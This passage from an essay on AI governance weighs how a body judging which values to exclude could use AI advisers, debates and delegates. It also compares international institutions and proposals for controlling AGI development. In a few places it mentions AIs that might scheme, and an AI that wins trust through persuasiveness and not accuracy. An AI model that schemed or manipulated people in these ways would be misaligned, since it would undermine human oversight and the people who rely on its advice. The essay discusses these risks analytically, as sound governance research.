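Banning AI advice altogether would leave members badly equipped. They may have to decide whether a new kind of program feels pain, using evidence that fills thousands of pages, while the controller's lawyers use the best AI available. Chatbots can mislead people, but they can also teach them, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which conversations with AI raised people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did.

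AI can also help a divided group find common ground. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine of 2024, which collects people's opinions, drafts statements that everyone might accept and revises them after criticism. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a large British study preferred its statements to those of human mediators. A body on exclusions could use such a system to draft its definition of cruelty. But a statement can please nearly everyone and still leave out the views of 4 percent of humanity, and whoever ran the system would have the same influence as the facilitators of a citizens' assembly.

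In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) support using AI summaries of a group's views to help its members understand one another, but warn against letting the summaries settle binding decisions. They argue that a group has no single will for a machine to discover, and that the designers' choices affect the summaries. An exclusion ruling is binding, so the AI could suggest wording, but the members would have to vote on it themselves.

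### AI in the members' seats

Low and colleagues built Habermolt, a platform that goes beyond mediation by giving each user an AI agent to represent her. The agent interviews her, remembers her views and joins discussions on her behalf, and she can later correct what it said. With delegates like this, all of humanity could take part in every ruling, and no small faith would be left out because a lottery picked none of its members.

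The delegates' opinions were suspiciously alike, however. On a scale where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Opinions were no more varied among agents from outside the platform, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, or among agents that knew more about their users.

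An AI delegate's influence can also depend on which model it runs on. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran nearly 6,000 simulated discussions about dividing a budget. Delegates did better for the people they represented if they wrote more, cooperated less or spoke later. Those running on Claude Opus 5 also did better than those running on models from four other companies. A controller could therefore lend its best model to people it liked and keep it from the tradition's followers, even if everyone had one vote. Most of the 746 people who tried the system preferred to speak for themselves.

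Bentham's Bulldog would eventually leave the judgment itself to AIs, expecting them to be more virtuous, cleverer and faster than people. On this view, advice alone might not be enough, because people seldom defer to experts on moral questions and might not believe an AI that told them something unwelcome. The essay's conditions for handing over the judgment are strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, stable preferences that still change for good reasons, and a record of sound decisions when less is at stake. Philosophers could also judge whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans.

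That last test worries me less as a standard than as an exam, because an AI that was merely very persuasive might pass it.

The controller could also practise on a private copy of the AI, trying millions of arguments until it found one that changed the AI's mind. If every decision depended on the same AI, r would be 1 and the body would be equivalent to a single judge, however many people had agreed to the arrangement.

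### Safeguards on advice

Adversarial hearings have the best evidence behind them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technical developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate between two AIs. A single AI arguing for one answer made no significant difference. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy more, from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

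These results are modest, since guessing would have got half the answers right, and the questions were factual. Both debaters also ran on the same model, whereas the tradition in case A would face a stronger AI than its own. The body could require both sides to use the same model, owned by neither, and limit their arguments to human length and speed, because that limit removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. Citizens drawn by lot would gain most from such hearings, because they start with the least knowledge. AI delegates might gain nothing. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, possibly by chance.

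The body's composition still matters. Carro and colleagues found that, on panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. On diverse panels, the opposite was true.

With a closed record, members would consider only evidence that both sides had seen and could answer, and they wouldn't talk privately with any AI. A closed record also suits citizens best, because they can hand in their phones for two weeks, while a government can't stop using AI for the length of a case. But the citizens may have talked to the controller's AI every day for years before the lottery picked them. If the controller could slant the AI's answers to everybody, it wouldn't need to know in advance who would be picked.

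Because persuasion fades, a second vote six months later would reduce the AI's influence, provided it couldn't talk to members again in between. Experts with fixed terms could easily vote twice, but calling back the same 150 citizens would give the controller half a year to find and bribe them.

Advisers from rival developers would reduce the correlation between members' errors. Suppose three AIs each advise 50 of the 150 citizens, and r is 0.2 within each group. If the three AIs' errors are independent, the body is equivalent to about 14 independent judges, compared with five if all the citizens shared one adviser. If members with different advisers still have a correlation of 0.1, the figure is only seven. Habermolt's similar-sounding agents suggest that different models share errors. In case B the developers might also share an interest, since all of them would save money if the body decided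 that programs can't suffer. Citizens and small states would gain most from a choice of advisers, because large governments can already afford their own.

A warning about AI persuasion would be easy to give every member. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short general warning in two studies with 3,208 participants and found that it offered some protection. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that people are harder to persuade if they think a chatbot is politically biased. Members should therefore know who owns each AI adviser, although the controller could exploit this effect by accusing an honest adviser of bias.

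Independent auditors could check the claims in the record and ask each adviser the same questions from both sides. Experts would gain most from this, because they can follow a technical audit and question the people who wrote it. But removing false claims wouldn't make an AI harmless. In the *Science* study, telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so a controller could probably do nearly as well with carefully selected true claims. The auditors would also have to run the approved model themselves, because the controller could otherwise replace it with a more persuasive version of the same size just before the hearing.

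## Whether the controller would join and obey

Secret ballots, audits and closed records help only if the controller has agreed to let the body judge it. A controller that dislikes the body's composition can stay out, and taking a share of the future from the owner of the strongest AI would then be very difficult. The designs that would constrain a controller most are also the ones it has most reason to refuse. If votes in a chamber of states were weighted by the square root of population, the United States would have about 2 percent of them. About six of 150 citizens drawn by lot would be American. If the American government were the controller, it would seem to have little reason to join under either design.

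### What strong states have agreed to

Strong states have generally accepted equal votes where they had little to lose, as in the UN General Assembly, and insisted on extra votes or a veto where they had more to lose, as in the Security Council. The table gives other examples from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026).

| Organisation | What it does | What strong states got |
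|---|---|---|
| GATT (1947–1995) | Hosted trade talks, and members could easily leave | One vote each, like everyone else |
| International Monetary Fund | Lends members' money | Votes mostly by economic size, and an effective American veto on changes that need 85 percent |
| NATO | Organises members' common defence | A veto for every member |
| ITER | Builds an experimental fusion reactor with members' money | Votes by contribution, with 45.6 percent for Europe |

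According to Forethought, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was part of a plan for a larger trade organisation, which never started because its votes weren't weighted in favour of Western powers. The same powers joined GATT even though it gave each member an equal vote.

The review is rough, since it took about 20 hours and much of the information came from conversations with language models. The pattern also has exceptions, such as the physics laboratory CERN, which spends a lot of its members' money and gives each of them one vote. But of the organisations that states founded in the decades after the Second World War, about 35 percent required unanimity and 20 percent weighted their votes, so more than half offered a strong state a veto or the prospect of extra votes.

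Posner and Sykes, in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, blame the difficulty of designing a good voting system more than the great powers. They think the problem could be solved in theory by quadratic voting, in which members buy votes and the total price rises with the square of the number bought, so ten votes cost 100 times as much as one. A controller might well join such a body, but if it spent 10,000 times as much as an ordinary member, it would have 100 times as many votes.

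### The United States outside the Seabed Authority

In 1982 the Reagan administration refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because of its rules for mining the deep seabed. In 1994 states changed those rules, giving groups of countries chambers that can block the Seabed Authority's decisions. The Nixon administration had proposed this approach in 1970, according to UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. Accession to the Law of the Sea Convention*. The changes also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's Council if it joined. The American government signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never consented to it.

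Forethought's explanation, that the United States stayed out because it didn't get the weighted votes it wanted, is probably too simple. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, later supported joining and thought the 1994 agreement had dealt with Reagan's concerns about mining, according to *The Convention on the Law of the Sea*, a US Navy page. In 2012 six generals and admirals appeared before a Senate committee to discuss the treaty, which the Defense Department supports because it protects freedom of navigation. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *United States and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea* says every president after Reagan has favoured joining. That is hard to reconcile with Donald Trump's April 2025 order to speed up permits for mining the international seabed without the Authority.

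The resistance came mainly from senators. In July 2012, 34 Republicans pledged to vote against the treaty, enough to block it because ratification takes 67 of the 100 votes (Wikipedia, *United States non ratification of the UNCLOS*). Republican senators had complained at a hearing that billions of dollars would pass through the Authority to developing countries, and that the treaty would force the United States to meet limits on greenhouse gases (E-International Relations).

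Some opponents did care about the voting rules. UNCLOS Debate's *US has permanent seat on ISA but not a veto* quotes the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, which objected that the United States would have no veto and couldn't stop the other chambers from blocking mining rules it wanted. Improving the voting rules didn't settle the dispute, however. The founders of a body on exclusions could likewise offer a controller the votes it had asked for, and it might still refuse to join because its legislature, shareholders or voters disliked something else.

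### How Intelsat brought in the strongest member

In 1964 the United States was the dominant country in satellites, but it still joined several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in founding Intelsat to own and run a global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the bargain these countries made.

The United States had the technology and the money to build the network alone. But imposing a network on everybody would have spoiled the propaganda victory it wanted over the Soviet Union. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. And it wanted to prevent a private monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve poor countries.

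Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it was likely to use the network. The United States began with about 60 percent, and a limit on new members' votes guaranteed that it would keep at least 50.5 percent. But for 14 kinds of important decision, it needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European country had to agree.

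If members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. The Americans could then go ahead with the support of only Canada, Australia and Japan. Europe could delay a launch for two months but couldn't prevent it. In practice members took most decisions unanimously, perhaps partly because everyone knew what the result of a vote would be.

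A body that excludes values would handle both test cases badly under this rule. In case B, the controller could block any ruling with its own votes. In case A, the controller could exclude the harmless tradition with the help of a few friendly governments.

The American advantage didn't last. The 1964 agreement was temporary and obliged the United States to negotiate a new one, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 percent. The Americans had expected this because they thought their technological lead would shrink, and they cared most about early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use.

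A similar bargain over AI could go wrong in two ways. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if its lead in AI grows. And if exclusion rulings can be permanent, a controller that dominates the body for its first nine years could exclude everyone it dislikes before the fairer rules begin. The founders could reduce the second danger by letting a temporary body order pauses but not permanent exclusions.

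### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought has turned this history into a plan for developing AI, with a draft treaty. The plan is the closest thing to a detailed design for sharing power with a controller, although it covers building AGI, not judging values. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), Forethought describes the plan as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

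The plan has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four matter to the supply of computer chips. Members would agree to ban the most advanced AI training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. China could join later. Forethought admits that this membership is unjust to most of the world and defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any real international control.

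Votes would follow ownership, except that companies would get none. The United States would own 52 percent, the other founders 15 percent between them, and countries that keep the rules 10 percent. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including when to release a model and what limits to put on its goals, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). If the project has a monopoly on AGI, the decision about limits could have much the same effect as an exclusion ruling, because a group that no AI will help could make little use of a galaxy. The draft treaty suggests that the limits should prevent the AI from being loyal to one country or person.

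The United States could block any major decision, since the other owners have at most 48 percent of the votes. Any four founders could also block one, for example Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and New Zealand, which have roughly 90 million people in total. To pass a decision, the United States would need five other founders and nearly 15 percent more of the votes. The support of all eight other founders would put it only a third of a percentage point over the required share.

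The draft treaty is weaker than this. It requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions but not the founders' agreement, which appears only in the summary and the explanation of the plan. It also doesn't specify whether shares without votes count towards the total. If they don't, and companies buy the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of the shares would carry votes. The American share of the votes would then be 52/77, or 67.5 percent, just over two thirds. Unsold shares could have the same effect, so the United States might have two thirds of the votes on the opening day.

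| Decision | Can the United States pass it alone? | Who can block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | Only the United States |
| Major, as the plan describes it | No | The United States, or any four founders |
| Major, as the treaty is drafted, if no one can vote with the 23 percent | Yes, if shares without votes don't count | Only the United States |

Amending the treaty is also a major decision, so a country that passed two thirds because of this gap could rewrite all the other rules by itself. This looks like an oversight in an early draft, and it would be easy to correct by writing the founders' condition into the treaty and capping the American share of votes cast. But it shows how a controller could agree to share power and then regain it through a little-read clause about shares.

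If the American government were the controller, the corrected version would protect the tradition in case A fairly well, provided four founders were willing to defend it. That version wouldn't stop the cruelty in case B. If the controller were the company hired to build the AI, the company would have no votes, but the voters would all depend on what it told them.

### Switches that several countries hold

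The plan includes safeguards against a controller that loses a vote and ignores the result. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would be able to shut them down. If technically possible, the founders would also divide the trained AI among themselves, so that using it would require the consent of two thirds of them.

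None of the bodies described so far has anything like this power over a disobedient controller. But a shutdown is a drastic measure. Governments might use it to stop a coup or to end torment on a huge scale. They would be much less likely to switch off an AI that runs their hospitals if the controller had seized the resources of an unpopular religion. The arrangement could also fail if the controller secretly built a rival system, or if the shared AI had already helped the controller become powerful enough to ignore the others.

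Forethought thinks the United States might accept all this in return for money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. America's allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI or start a rival project. Forethought adds that these threats may not need to be very credible because the plan requires so little of the United States. It also acknowledges, in its introduction to the series, that the plan is feasible because it limits other countries' influence to a few decisions.

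### A one-month convention

A different proposal would settle the rules at a single conference. Forethought suggests that the United States commit in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for a month once a panel of experts decides that AI progress has reached an agreed threshold. During the month, delegates would draft treaties on questions such as who may use resources in space and what rights digital minds should have.

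Any country could send delegates if it also paused its advanced AI development, let others verify this and refrained from aggression such as stealing AI models. This would admit far more countries, including China, than the list of nine founders does. Countries with no advanced AI would qualify almost automatically. But the delegates would only provide input, and the United States would probably still be "calling the shots". The tradition in case A would have no delegate unless some government sent one.

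Forethought considers the objection that the treaties will be unenforceable because the United States will soon have all the power. It answers that the United States might keep its promises voluntarily, or that the treaties could reserve all further development for an international project. The second answer is better, but it makes the convention depend on something like Intelsat for AGI to enforce its results. Forethought is open to giving other countries more power but doesn't recommend it because it would be much less politically feasible.

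The most useful part of the idea is its timing, because the convention would meet before any country was so far ahead that the others could no longer put pressure on it. A reader of the proposal added that countries which don't expect rapid progress might make larger concessions, because they think they will never have to honor them. A future controller might sign a strict treaty for the same reason, but it would also be the most likely to break it.

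### A judgment that the United States ignored

A controller can also accept a court's authority and reject it after losing. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting the Contras, rebels who were trying to overthrow its government. The United States had accepted the court's general authority in 1946. It argued that the court couldn't hear this case, lost that argument in November 1984 and stopped taking part in the case two months later. In October 1985 it announced that it was withdrawing its general acceptance.

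The court decided *Nicaragua v. United States* on 27 June 1986. By 12 votes to 3 on the main points, it found that the United States had broken international law and ordered it to stop and pay compensation. The American government rejected the judgment, and Congress approved another 100 million dollars for the Contras that year.

Under the UN Charter, a state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. After Nicaragua did so, 11 of the Council's 15 members voted in October 1986 for a resolution calling for full compliance, but the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly passed a similar but non-binding resolution. In 1991, a new Nicaraguan government that wanted better relations with Washington dropped the case, and Nicaragua never received compensation under the judgment.

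The American judge was one of the three dissenters, but the composition of the court made no difference to the outcome. Its members were very independent of the losing side, but the court's ruling still went unenforced because only a council could enforce it, and the losing side had a veto there. If a controller in case B can block enforcement, it doesn't need to capture any of the body's members.

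### What AI companies have accepted

The leading American AI companies recently agreed to voluntary oversight. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, be optimistic and "police yourselves".

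Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. A team inside the company checks that the monitoring works, and so does an independent auditor. An independent committee of the company's board then reads the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

The accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single method of testing. The company itself set up the board committee, just as Meta set up its Oversight Board. Outsiders can report that a company's controls don't work, but the accord gives them no power to overrule the company. The accord covers only the safety of AI systems, and none of the companies has agreed to let anyone decide which values its AI may serve.

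The promises have at least become more specific. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group (Folha de Pernambuco, *EUA*, 2026). The accord also allows for parts of it to become law (ABP Live, *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*). Signing a one-page text and setting deadlines took just over two months, far less than most treaties need, partly because the companies gave up so little.

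### A weak body or a strong one

One argument for founding a weak body first is that a strong one protects nobody if the controller doesn't join. A weak body can at least hold hearings, publish what it finds and get the controller used to answering questions. It may also grow stronger, as Intelsat did when the American share of the votes fell.

But weak bodies don't always develop as their less powerful members want. In the 1990s the largest trading powers strengthened world trade rules by announcing that they would leave GATT and join the new World Trade Organization. Other members had to follow or lose the benefits of trading with those powers under GATT, and some complained of coercion. A controller could change a body on exclusions in the same way.

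A weak body may also be worse than none in case A. If the controller seizes the tradition's share by itself, everyone can see what it is doing. But a ruling passed with its own votes and those of a few allies makes the seizure look like a decision by humanity, and gives other countries an excuse not to interfere.

The alternative is to design a strong body and then make the controller join. This is most plausible while the controller still needs other people's chips, researchers and markets, but it is dangerous. Forethought's list of possible threats against an American project includes cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war, and a country that signs under threat has a strong reason to cheat later. A coalition that forced the world's most powerful party to obey might also become the new controller.

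The choice between a strong body and a weak one depends partly on the odds. Suppose, using invented figures, that a strong body would prevent domination 80 percent of the time if the controller joined, and a weak one 30 percent of the time. If the controller would certainly join the weak body, holding out for the strong one makes sense only if the chance of getting it is better than 3 in 8. The chance would have to be higher still if a failed attempt could lead to war.

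The founders might improve the odds that the controller joins and obeys by limiting the body's powers instead of compromising on its members. A controller with ordinary values has good reason to fear a body of strangers that can exclude anything it considers harmful, but much less reason if those strangers can only forbid tormenting minds just to make them suffer. Strong states accepted equal votes in GATT because they couldn't lose much there, and a controller might accept a citizens' jury for the same reason.

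The controller in case B would still refuse, because the narrow rule forbids what it wants to do. But it would have to explain its refusal to allies, employees and suppliers who knew how little the body was asking. They might then be more willing to withhold the chips and labour it still needed.
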